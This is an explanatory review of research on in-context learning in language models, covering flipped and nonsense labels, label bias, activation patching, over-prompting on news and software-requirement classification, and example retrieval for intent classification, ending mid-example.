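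When the labels in the examples were flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. They stopped applying the usual meaning of the labels but did not adopt the opposite one. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%.

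Unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", were easier. Larger models lost very little accuracy when these replaced the real labels, while small models lost a lot. On the inference test RTE, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters but was well above it at 540 billion.

With unrelated labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, scored 9.6 points higher than the base model. But no version of Flan-PaLM scored below chance when the labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models better at learning new labels and even more reliant on the meaning of familiar ones. The result for flipped labels can't be a general rule, since text-davinci-002 followed them and also belongs to an instruction-tuned family. Each dataset had only 100 test items, so differences of a few points mean little.

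Kossen and colleagues dispute the idea that only large models can learn labels that contradict their usual meaning. Given enough examples, their smaller models also learned flipped labels to some extent. Even the large models remained less certain with flipped labels than with normal ones, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Explaining the swap in the prompt helped when there were few examples but not when there were many. The models learned the labels "A" and "B" more slowly than the normal labels but faster than the flipped ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class.

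Newer small models have the same problem. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. On film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 92.5% accurate with correct labels and 47.4% accurate with flipped ones. A model that fully followed the flipped labels would score 0%, so the examples disrupted the usual classification without replacing it. The paper's headline result is that models were never both correct and in line with the flipped labels. This is true by definition, because a flipped label always differs from the correct one, so it is not evidence of what the models can or cannot learn.

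Fine-tuning handles reversed labels better than prompting alone. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares the methods on a navigation task with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Prompting alone struggled, and fine-tuning did significantly better. Examples in a prompt can still overcome other expectations. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples greatly raised the probability of correct answers about images that contradicted what the models had learned to expect. The answers kept their ordinary meaning, which may have made the task easier than labeling praise "negative".

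### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared three kinds of labels on the same 16 datasets, using GPT-3, Llama and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They define task recognition as the part of performance that does not depend on which text goes with which label:

```
p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, example texts, example labels)
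```

The examples on the right-hand side contain the same texts and labels but give no information about which label belongs to which text. Random labels measure how well the model can do the task without that information. Pan and colleagues measured task learning, the ability to pick up a new link between texts and labels, by using numbers, letters or symbols as labels and removing all task descriptions. They also assigned these labels to classes at random for every test item, because even "0" was somewhat associated with "negative".

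Task recognition hardly improved with larger models or more examples. With eight examples and random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model already scored about 10 points above guessing. Task learning was weak in small models but improved steeply with model size and, in large models, with the number of examples. With 16 examples and abstract labels, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with ordinary labels. Learning was slower on natural language inference than on sentiment.

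This explains most of the apparent conflict. Small models with few examples benefit mostly from recognising the task, so random labels do little harm. Larger models also learn from the input-label pairs, so wrong labels hurt them more. It also explains how the largest GPT-3 could learn abstract labels in this study but fail to reverse familiar ones in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Abstract labels such as numbers have no strong meaning for the model to overcome, unlike a word such as "positive".

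Studies disagree about small models. Pan and colleagues found no significant gap between random and correct labels when small models had eight examples, while Kossen and colleagues found a gap in most of the tasks such models could do, especially in the models' probabilities. It's therefore safer to treat the two abilities as a matter of degree than to look for a size at which learning begins. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

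### Eight examples with the same label

The prompts in these experiments usually contained examples of more than one label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested prompts whose examples all had the same label. The main task was to label short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". Liu put eight examples labelled "cat" into the prompt and tested the model on descriptions of dogs. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

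| Base model | Eight "cat" labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 86% |

Accuracy collapsed in the same way when the two animals swapped roles, and when the labels were positive and negative, hot and cold, or big and small. In all twelve combinations of three models and four tasks, accuracy was below 15% when all the examples had the same label, and 64 to 100 percentage points higher when the labels were balanced. Doubling the number of examples to 16 did not help Pythia, which still scored 0%.

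With balanced labels, four of the six models scored between 51% and 60%, not much better than chance. Liu reports that Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 8B got 90% to 100% right without any examples, so even balanced examples seem to have made some of the small models worse. Qwen3 8B is the most convincing case of harm from identical labels, since it could do the task when the labels were balanced and failed completely when they were identical.

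When the labels were changed one at a time, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on dogs dropped sharply at the last change. It got 42% of the dogs right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and none with eight "cat" labels. Liu interprets this as a threshold, but the last change also removed the only "dog" label from the examples.

Position also mattered. Putting one correct "dog" example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while putting it first had no effect. The 42% may therefore be an average of prompts with the "dog" label late and prompts with it early. Liu recommends ending a prompt with an example from a different class. The accuracy figure covers only the dogs, so it doesn't show whether the models could still recognise cats after this change.

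Label bias explains part of the collapse in accuracy. Contextual calibration raised Pythia's accuracy on the dog task from 0% to 60%. It fully restored accuracy on an arithmetic task but had no effect on a negation task.

An ordinary prompt may protect a model better than Liu's, which contained no instruction. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B still lost 52 to 87 points when they received the examples as plain text. Llama lost only 18 points with its normal chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation. Qwen behaved unpredictably with its template and did better when the examples all had the same label than when the labels were balanced. Gemma 2's answers stayed close to balanced with the one-shot prompts of Dikaios and colleagues, but those prompts listed all the labels, and one example gives a model weaker evidence than eight examples do.

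Liu tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, most of them base models. Liu often used only 10 test items per class and reused them with different orders of the examples. The repeated runs show how much the order matters, but not how the effect varies across a wider range of inputs. The gap for Pythia on the animal task is 56 points in one set of results and 64 in another. The collapse is much larger than this discrepancy, but its exact size is uncertain.

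### Nonsense words and missing labels

Liu then replaced the animal names with nonsense. When all eight examples had the label "foo", four models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability for the next word. In another version, the labels came from the five tokens "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Together, these five received between 42% and 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%.

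Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers. The results with varied nonsense labels are good evidence that models copy from a set of words even when no single word dominates. But 33% to 58% of the probability went to other words, so the models did not treat the list as complete. The low probability of "dog" is weaker evidence for Liu's conclusion than it looks. In a related test without any examples, the correct animal also had a probability of at most 0.2%, because nothing in the prompt leads a base model to continue a description with a one-word label. The nonsense examples therefore failed to make "dog" likely, rather than suppressing an answer that was already likely.

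Liu tested three models on 20 items with four classes (dog, cat, bird and fish). With balanced examples, accuracy was 78% to 92%. When all eight examples had the same label, accuracy was 0%, and that label received 83% to 98% of the probability. With random labels, accuracy was 45% to 73%. The loss was substantial for some models, and Pythia's drop from 78% to 46% was much larger than the average loss in the study by Min and colleagues.

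In another version, the examples used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog". Pythia labelled only 1% of the dogs correctly, but Llama 3.2 1B got 44% right and Qwen3 8B 46%. For these two models, the probability of "dog" was 0.35 and 0.41, lower than with balanced examples but much higher than with no examples (about 0.002 or less). They must have recognised that the answers were names of animals and supplied a missing one. This contradicts the idea of a closed list and is what one would expect from task recognition.

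Experiments with two-word labels showed that models also copy the form of an answer. When the examples used "very positive" and "very negative", the probability of "very" as the first word rose from less than 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. The second word then followed the label that all the examples shared.

### Activation patching

Liu used activation patching to find where the collapse happens inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each passes on a set of numbers called activations. The researcher runs the model on a prompt that produces the right answer and saves the activations. Then the researcher runs it on the prompt that fails, replacing the activations from selected layers with the saved ones. If the answer improves, those layers carry information that affects the answer.

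Both prompts had the same description to classify, but the failing prompt had eight "cat" labels and the other had balanced labels. Liu replaced the output of three of Pythia's 16 attention layers, the parts that move information between words, at the last position in the prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the same as with the balanced prompt (0.443). Few other sets of three layers had such an effect, and the average set, out of all 560, recovered 18% of the difference between the prompts. Llama 3.2 1B needed five layers to recover 89% of the difference.

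Replacing these activations restores the answer, but this doesn't show that the layers have a mechanism specific to this failure. When Liu switched off the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that most strongly promoted "cat", the collapse remained and the model did worse with balanced labels. These heads seem to promote labels in general.

Liu also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities, as if the model ended there. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers favoured the right animal almost every time, even with eight "cat" labels. Later layers then overrode these correct answers, and accuracy fell to 0%. With balanced labels, the later layers also reduced accuracy, but only from about 100% to 49%.

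### Explanations of in-context learning

In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. According to this theory, a model learns many possible tasks during training and uses the examples as evidence about which one it is facing. Its answer is an average over the tasks, weighted by how likely each one is:

```
p(y | x, examples) = sum over tasks t of p(t | examples) * p(y | x, t)
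```

The theory accounts well for random labels, since film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment classification even if some of the labels are wrong. It can also explain new labels, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that both flipped and unrelated labels fit Bayesian updating. The results of Kossen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. An ideal learner should become more certain of a flipped rule as it sees more examples, but the models' certainty levelled off. Their answers also depended on whether the normal or the flipped examples came last, even when the numbers of each were the same. A Bayesian learner would do this only if it expected the task to change partway through.

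Results with identical labels are weak evidence against the theory, because a Bayesian learner might also conclude that the answer is always "cat". Considering only the labels, the probability of eight "cat" labels is 1/256 if both answers are equally common, and 1 if the answer is always "cat". A learner that initially gave the second possibility a 1% chance would now give it 72%. A single "dog" label rules out that possibility, so the learner would also show a jump between seven and eight "cat" labels.

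The varied nonsense labels are a better test of the Bayesian theory. Liu argues that they match no task from training, so the models should have fallen back on sensible answers, but they didn't. A Bayesian could reply that training data contain plenty of arbitrary codes and that "the label is one of these odd words" is a task like any other. The theory is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which tasks a model could infer and how likely each one is.

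Olsson and colleagues offered a more mechanical explanation in 2022, based on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how they work in a small model with two layers. When C follows B in the text, a head in the first layer stores at C the information that B came before it. If B appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies C. Removing induction heads from such a model impairs in-context learning, and during training they appear at about the same time as that ability sharply improves.

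Literal copying explains why a model repeats "cat" or "foo" after eight identical labels, but not how it classifies a sentence it has never seen or supplies "dog" when that label is missing. For those, the model has to match on meaning as well as on words.

Lean Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model's early layers gather information about each example at its label word, and that later layers use this information to produce the answer. This fits the experiments in which models learned abstract labels. Liu objects that the account doesn't predict that models would reach a correct intermediate answer and then override it in later layers.

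Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, combine the two mechanisms. They studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts with up to twelve examples and two labels, often invented. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. Later heads are induction heads that look for a matching class instead of a matching word. They compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the label where they find a match.

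Replacing one example sentence with a sentence from the other class shifted the log-odds between the two labels by 2.87 on average, compared with 0.08 when the replacement had the same class and length as the original. The labels therefore pass on a sentence's class and little else about it that affects the answer.

If every label in the prompt is "cat", this mechanism can only return "cat", whichever example matches best. That would account for the collapse in Liu's experiment and for the copying of nonsense words. Gao and Gao also found that when labels are ordinary words, part of the answer depends on the words' meaning and comes from outside this circuit. This could explain how two of Liu's models answered "dog" even though no example had that label.

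The circuit may also help explain the difference between model sizes. Some of its heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract recency bias. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, these heads increasingly counteracted the ordinary meaning of the label words as the models got better at following flipped labels.

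## Adding examples one by one: news topics and software requirements

Dwivedi and Soni increased the number of examples in the prompt in small steps and found that some models sort news articles less accurately with two or eight examples than with none. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, report similar declines for software requirements. They use the term "over-prompting" for a fall in performance caused by adding examples beyond the best number. Neither experiment isolates the number of examples, because a longer list also changes which labels appear, which label comes last and how closely the examples resemble the new input.

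### Zero to eight examples for four news topics

AG News contains short news items about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. Dwivedi and Soni drew 200 articles from its test set and ran five models on them with up to eight examples in the prompt. The models always output the most probable next token and stopped after 20 tokens. The table gives macro F1 for each number of examples.

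| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Dwivedi and Soni see four patterns in the results. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini did well without examples and gained 4 and 5 points at their best settings, but these gains could be due to chance (p = 0.23 and 0.12). The researchers estimate that reliably detecting a 4-point gain would take at least 700 articles.

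Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from a single example and lost nearly all of that gain with eight. Llama 4 Scout's best score came with no examples. Its score rose and fell between one and five examples, although the paper's abstract calls the decline monotonic. Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score of the five models, lost 27 points with two examples, and recovered about half of that loss with five.

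Chance in which articles were sampled does not explain the large differences. For Llama 3.3 70B, the 95% confidence interval is 0.86 to 0.94 without examples and 0.57 to 0.69 with two. However, the effect size (Cohen's d) of 10.98 that Dwivedi and Soni report for Llama 3.1 8B's improvement is not a reliable measure. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. When a model is right about half the time, that standard deviation is about 0.5, so a gain of 34 points gives a d of roughly 0.8. They may have divided by the much smaller uncertainty of the average instead.

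### Parse failures

The table shows corrected scores for Llama 3.3 70B. At first, the scoring program could not find a label in many of this model's outputs and counted those outputs as errors.

| Examples | Parse failures, first parser | Macro F1, first parser | Parse failures, corrected parser | Macro F1, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.54 | 0% | 0.76 |
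| 2 | 62% | 0.37 | 0% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.30 | 0% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.26 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.51 | 2% | 0.78 |

With five examples, correcting the parser tripled the model's score. The first parser would have made this model look like the worst of the five, although it was the best of them without examples.

Dwivedi and Soni explain that longer prompts led the model to write whole sentences instead of a bare label. They quote an output that discusses an article about diplomacy and ends with the label "World". Their corrected parser accepts an output that exactly matches one of the four labels, and otherwise searches the text for a pattern that matches any of them.

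This explanation does not fit the published code. The first parser, as printed, also searches for a label anywhere in the output, so it would have found "World" in that sentence. The sentence is longer than 20 tokens, so the model should have stopped before reaching the label. The code, the quoted output or the settings must differ from those in the researchers' actual run, so the cause of the failures is unknown.

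The corrected parser could also make mistakes. It returns the first category name it finds, regardless of capitalization, and "world", "sports" and "business" are ordinary words. If a model wrote "This covers business deals in football, so Sports", the parser would record "Business". Such errors may have lowered some of the scores for Llama 3.3 70B, but they can't explain the whole curve, because the first parser failed most often at five examples, where the corrected score had already recovered.

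Excluding the unreadable outputs doesn't solve the problem either, because they may come mostly from one class. Dwivedi and Soni recommend publishing the failure rate next to F1 and reading a sample of the raw outputs, and their own paper shows why this is good advice.

A failure rate of 76% is unusual for a large model. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) counted invalid answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on topics with about 2,500 to 3,600 items each. Most prompts produced none or one, but a single prompt wording produced 53 to 74 on each of three topics, or about 2%. Small models can fail far more often. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) dropped the 2-billion-parameter Gemma from *Seeing the Unseen* because up to 59% of its outputs contained none of the permitted labels.

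### Number, coverage and order

A prompt with one, two or three examples cannot show all four labels. Dwivedi and Soni balanced the classes where possible, so five examples cover every label and repeat one, and eight examples show each label twice. They also sorted the examples by class and used one fixed selection. Each column of their results therefore differs from the next in the number of examples, the labels shown, the texts and possibly the label of the last example.

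Missing labels could explain why Llama 3.3 70B did worse with one to three examples and partly recovered once the examples included all four labels. Leaving a label out of the examples also hurt some of the models in Liu's experiments, though those prompts had no instruction listing the labels. But Llama 4 Scout did not recover when all four labels were included, and Llama 3.1 8B did best with examples of only one or two labels and collapsed with two examples of each label.

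That collapse may come from sorting the examples by class. With eight examples in this order, the last two share a label, and recency bias would favour it. Wu and colleagues tested the same arrangement with Mistral 7B, using it to distinguish posts promoting illegal goods and services from harmless ones. Accuracy was noticeably lower with 32 or more examples when they were grouped by class. When the illicit examples came last, the model wrongly flagged many more harmless posts as illicit. A count of how often Llama 3.1 8B gave each label would show whether recency bias caused the collapse on AG News, but Dwivedi and Soni report results by class only as averages over all six settings.

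Their explanation is that eight examples overwhelm the model's context capacity. This is unlikely, because Llama 3.1 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens and eight short news items fill a tiny part of it.

Correcting for label bias can also raise a low score on AG News. In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025), a Qwen model given eight examples got 73.2% of the articles right. Contextual calibration raised this to 84.0%, and a related method raised it to 87.3%. Batch calibration, the more dependable method in Guo and Yuan's tests, reached only 74.7%.

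The texts of the examples matter as well. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes two sets of AG News examples with the same balanced labels in the same order. One set's texts leaned towards business and the other's towards sports. GPT-J misclassified the same technology article with both sets, apparently because it followed the themes of the examples rather than their labels.

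Other experiments make it doubtful that two examples generally harm Llama 3.3 70B. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for good prompts for a compressed version of this model, then tested the selected prompts on 500 AG News articles. These prompts averaged 88.8% accuracy when the search could add examples and 89.0% when it could not. The best prompt of all contained two examples and scored 91.0%, but because it was the best of many, it shows only what is possible with two examples. Another prompt with two examples, written by a rival search method, scored 23.6%, about the same as guessing. It probably produced unreadable answers, since prompts that produced no valid labels scored 23.2% in the same study.

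In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) averaged results over many selections of examples, drawing new random ones for every test article and repeating each experiment ten times. The accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an older base model, rose from 37% without examples to 83% with one, then stayed between 81% and 86% with up to eight. The jump resembles the one for Llama 3.1 8B, but no collapse follows. Averaging would hide a collapse that happens only with some selections, and Dwivedi and Soni, who used a single selection, may have picked one of those.

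*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* used a better design. It tested ten fixed sets of examples for each number from 1 to 32, balanced the labels whenever possible, and reported the average and the spread. The news results show that adding examples can greatly harm performance, but without a similar design they provide little evidence about which number is best. Dwivedi and Soni nevertheless advise against examples when a model's zero-shot F1 is above 0.85, yet they recommend two or three for Gemini Flash Lite, which was above that threshold. Their advice to try zero to three examples on one's own labelled data before choosing is safer.

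None of these prompts reached the 94% accuracy that Dwivedi and Soni cite for BERT fine-tuned on AG News. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared fine-tuned models of this kind with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AG News and three other datasets. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

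### Choosing examples for software requirements

A software requirement is a sentence that states what a program must do or what qualities it must have. "The system shall export reports as PDF files" is functional. "The system shall answer within two seconds" is non-functional and belongs to the more specific class of performance requirements.

Tang and colleagues used two datasets of requirement sentences. PURE has 6,118, each labelled functional or non-functional. PROMISE is much smaller and has finer labels. In *Are Prompts All You Need?*, Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025) count 625 requirements in PROMISE, 255 of them functional. The rest fall into eleven classes. The largest are usability (67) and security (66), and the smallest are legal (13), fault tolerance (10) and portability (1).

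If a program picks examples from PROMISE at random, the rare classes may not appear in the prompt. Tang and colleagues therefore used stratified sampling. Their program takes one example from each class in turn, then starts another round until it has enough. This keeps the classes balanced only until a rare class runs out of examples. With 80% of the data available for examples, fault tolerance has about eight, so it runs out after the eighth round, when the prompt contains around 90 examples. Any longer prompt has to include a larger share of examples from the common classes.

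They combined this with three ways of choosing examples. Random sampling ignores the new requirement. Semantic embedding uses a neural network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the examples whose numbers are most similar to those of the new requirement. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) compares the words themselves. In its standard form, each word w in a text d gets a weight:

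```
weight(w, d) = (times w occurs in d) * log(N / n_w)
```

Here N is the number of texts and n_w is the number of texts that contain w. Suppose there are 500 requirements, and 480 of them contain "shall" while 5 contain "encrypt". With natural logarithms, one occurrence of "shall" has a weight of 0.04 and one of "encrypt" a weight of 4.6. Each requirement becomes a vector a with one weight for every word in the collection, and most of the weights are zero. The program compares the vectors a and b of two requirements by the cosine of the angle between them:

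```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
```

The method puts the k most similar examples into the prompt. For a new requirement about encrypting passwords, it would find other requirements that mention encryption or passwords, and these probably belong to the security class. The words "the system shall" hardly affect the similarity, although nearly every requirement contains them.

The paper does not specify how the two steps fit together. The program might take the most similar requirement of each class in every round, or it might first build a balanced pool and then search it for similar requirements. In the second case, similarity can affect which examples appear only if the pool contains more examples than the prompt uses.

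Six of the seven models were best at separating functional from non-functional requirements in PROMISE when their examples were selected with TF-IDF. Wu and colleagues, working with mostly Chinese posts, found a slight advantage for embeddings over BM25, which, like TF-IDF, is based on shared words. Word matching suits requirements because they use a small technical vocabulary, while sellers of illegal goods disguise their wording. In both studies, choosing similar examples usually worked better than choosing at random.

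### Peaks and declines with up to 160 examples

The table shows how each model's performance changed as Tang and colleagues added examples chosen by TF-IDF. They scored the two-class task by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighting each class by its size.

| Model | PURE, 2 classes | PROMISE, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levels off | Gains again between 120 and 160 |
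| GPT-4o | Slow decline | No marked drop |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Slow decline | No marked drop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Slow decline | Steep decline |
| Mistral 7B | Keeps improving | Weighted F1 steady, macro F1 rises and then falls |
| Gemma 3 4B | Slow decline | Steep decline |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Declines from the start | Steep decline, worst beyond 80 |

On PURE, the models whose performance peaked and then declined did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples. On the two-class version of PROMISE, Llama 3.1 8B did best with 10 to 20, reaching a weighted F1 of 95% in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each requirement once. DeepSeek-V3 matched it, and the best fine-tuned model scored 94%. Tang and colleagues call this an improvement on the state of the art, but the one-point lead amounts to about six requirements, and they chose the number of examples using the same dataset.

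With twelve classes, prompting did not beat fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 92% in cross-validation, Llama 3.1 8B 86% and GPT-4o 76%, while the best fine-tuned model reached 96%. Llama 3.1 8B had scored 90.0% on the single split that Tang and colleagues used to choose the number of examples, so part of that score was due to luck or to making that choice on the same split.

Macro F1 was generally lower than weighted F1, which means that the models did worse on rare classes. GPT-4o found four of the ten fault-tolerance requirements. A test set of one fifth of the data has about two items from that class, so a single answer can change its recall by 50 points, which makes the macro F1 curves rough. The cross-validation results seem to contain a copying error. GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral 7B have the same precision and recall in 19 of 20 entries for the non-functional classes, which is very unlikely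 for two different models.

Tang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o did badly because the labels followed an old version of an international standard for software quality. They relabelled PROMISE using only the nine high-level classes of the 2023 version. GPT-4o then did best of the seven models, with a weighted F1 of 90.5%, and all the models peaked with fewer examples than before. This fits their idea that examples matter less when labels match what a model already knows. But the relabelled dataset also has fewer classes and leaves out ambiguous ones such as "look and feel". Merging the old labels into broader classes, without updating them, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the new standard.

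### Possible causes of the decline

Tang and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to models' limited understanding of long prompts, and suggest that about 8 billion parameters may be the threshold for using examples well. Results from few models support this threshold. Gemma 3 4B declined and Llama 3.2 3B did badly, but Llama 3.1 8B also declined steeply with twelve classes, and GPT-4o declined on PURE. Mistral 7B, which is below the threshold, kept improving on PURE.

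The prompts were not very long either, since the requirements in PROMISE average about 20 words and 160 of them come to little more than 3,000. Wu and colleagues tested whether models can find one useful example among many by hiding an exact copy of the new post, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still answered almost perfectly, while Qwen 2.5 7B got worse in the longest prompts. Finding an exact copy is easier than weighing similar cases against one another, but the result shows that a model of this size can ignore a lot of irrelevant material.

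Tang and colleagues attribute Mistral's steady improvement to sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends to a limited stretch of preceding text, but they did not test this explanation. Sliding-window attention also did not prevent a decline in *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025), where Mistral 7B classified rows of data tables and its performance declined after 16 examples with all four prompting methods.

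Another explanation is that the average example gets less relevant as the prompt grows, because a program that picks the most similar examples first can only add less similar ones later. The hundredth-best match for a requirement about encryption may be about screen colours. This doesn't happen when examples are chosen at random, because the later ones are on average as relevant as the earlier ones.

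Label bias probably contributed too. With more than 20 examples on PROMISE, Llama 3.2 3B either labelled every requirement functional or seemed to pick labels at random. In cross-validation, it correctly labelled 98% of the functional requirements but only 24% of the others. This resembles the collapses Guo and Yuan observed with far shorter prompts. With twelve classes, the same model often gave several labels for one requirement, which is a format failure. Tang and colleagues did not correct for label bias or report parse failures, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

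Over-prompting also occurs on other datasets, sometimes only after many more examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of the questions on a science test correctly with 256 examples, but 73% with 512. Qwen 2.5 7B performed best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples.

### Two classes and thirteen

Wu and colleagues compared two tasks using posts from Twitter and search results. Models either labelled each post as illicit or benign, or chose among twelve kinds of illicit promotion and a benign class. The researchers balanced the classes, randomly selected up to 128 examples and averaged the results over ten draws, which avoids several problems of the news and requirements studies.

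Most models stopped improving at 16 to 32 examples when there were two classes. With thirteen classes, none had levelled off at 128 examples, and the scores of Llama and Mistral rose almost linearly. Wu and colleagues conclude that models need more examples to learn the boundaries between many classes.

Much of the difference may come from the number of examples per class. In the two-class task, 16 to 32 examples are 8 to 16 per class. With thirteen classes, the same number per class takes 104 to 208 examples, and the experiment ended at 128. The models might level off at the same number of examples per class in both tasks. Short prompts also miss some classes, since a random set of 16 examples leaves out three or four of the thirteen on average. Nearly every class appears in a set of 64, but the scores kept rising beyond that size, so the inclusion of missing classes can't explain all the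 gains.

An experiment with the labels gives better evidence that tasks with many classes are harder to learn. When Wu and colleagues replaced the label names with arbitrary symbols, Mistral needed about 32 examples to match its usual performance on the two-class task. On the thirteen-class task, it stayed well below its usual performance at every number of examples they tried.

In the paper's headline comparison with fine-tuning, Mistral reached an F1 of 0.943 on the two-class task with 200 examples in the prompt, close to the 0.948 it reached after one pass of fine-tuning on 4,480 labelled posts. The paper presents this as a 22-fold saving in labelled data. But the method as a whole still relied on thousands of labelled posts, because the program chose different examples by similarity for each post it classified, apparently from the same training set.

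Llama 3.1 8B kept improving with up to 128 examples when it sorted posts into thirteen kinds, but declined steeply as examples were added when it sorted requirements into twelve. Wu and colleagues chose examples at random and used classes of equal size, whereas Tang and colleagues added progressively less similar examples from classes of very unequal size. Testing both selection methods on both datasets would show whether this explains the different results. On tasks with even more labels, some models have kept improving with hundreds of examples.

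## Sorting customers' questions into 64 to 151 intents

A bank's chatbot has to work out what a customer wants. When there are dozens of possible intents, many of them similar, the examples in the prompt have to cover the right ones. Researchers have tried example retrieval, which picks a few stored examples for each new question, and many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples into one long prompt. Both can reach accuracies above 90%, and they seem to work largely because the model finds a few questions that resemble the new one. A classifier trained on plenty of labelled data often does as well or better, and it costs much less per question.

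### Similar intents and full prompts

Most of the experiments use three English datasets. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, in *Prompting for the Unknown*, give their sizes and an example from each:

| Dataset | Intents | Questions | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77 | 13,083 | My card is due to expire soon. | card about to expire |
| HWU64 | 64 | 11,106 | I need you to set an alarm | alarm set |
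| CLINC150 | 150 | 22,500 | The sound is too low | change volume |

All the intents in BANKING77 are about banking, and many involve a card. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the dataset's questions. "My physical card is not working" is labeled "card not working", while "i cant seem to activate card" is labeled "activate my card". The second customer also has a card that isn't working, so a model that knows only the label names could reasonably choose either label. An example of a failed activation would show the model which one is correct. Label names can also mislead. In CLINC150, "tell me about yourself" belongs to the intent "what is your name".

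One example per intent would show the model every label, but early models could not always fit that many examples. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, fit around 110 of these short questions into a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, enough for one example of each BANKING77 intent but not for the 150 in CLINC150. Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens held 145 CLINC150 examples in the layout used by Bertsch and colleagues, which is still fewer than one per label because they count "out of scope" as a 151st label.

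### How example retrieval works

Milios and colleagues dropped the requirement that the prompt show every label. Their program works as follows:

1. It starts with a pool of labelled questions, either five or ten per intent. For BANKING77, that makes 385 or 770.
2. A small neural network turns each question into an embedding, as in the requirements study. The network has 110 million parameters and learned from over a billion pairs of texts, none of them chosen for this task.
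3. The same network embeds the new question, and the program computes its cosine similarity to every question in the pool.
4. The program keeps the M most similar examples, usually 20.
5. It writes them into the prompt in order of increasing similarity, so the closest match comes right before the new question.
6. The language model continues the prompt with a text of its own.
7. The program embeds this text too and returns the label whose name is most similar to it.

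For a new question such as "Why won't my new card activate?", the end of the prompt might look like this. The three examples come from BANKING77, but the selection and the new question are invented.

```
Question: My card is due to expire soon.
Label: card about to expire

Question: My physical card is not working
Label: card not working

Question: i cant seem to activate card
Label: activate my card

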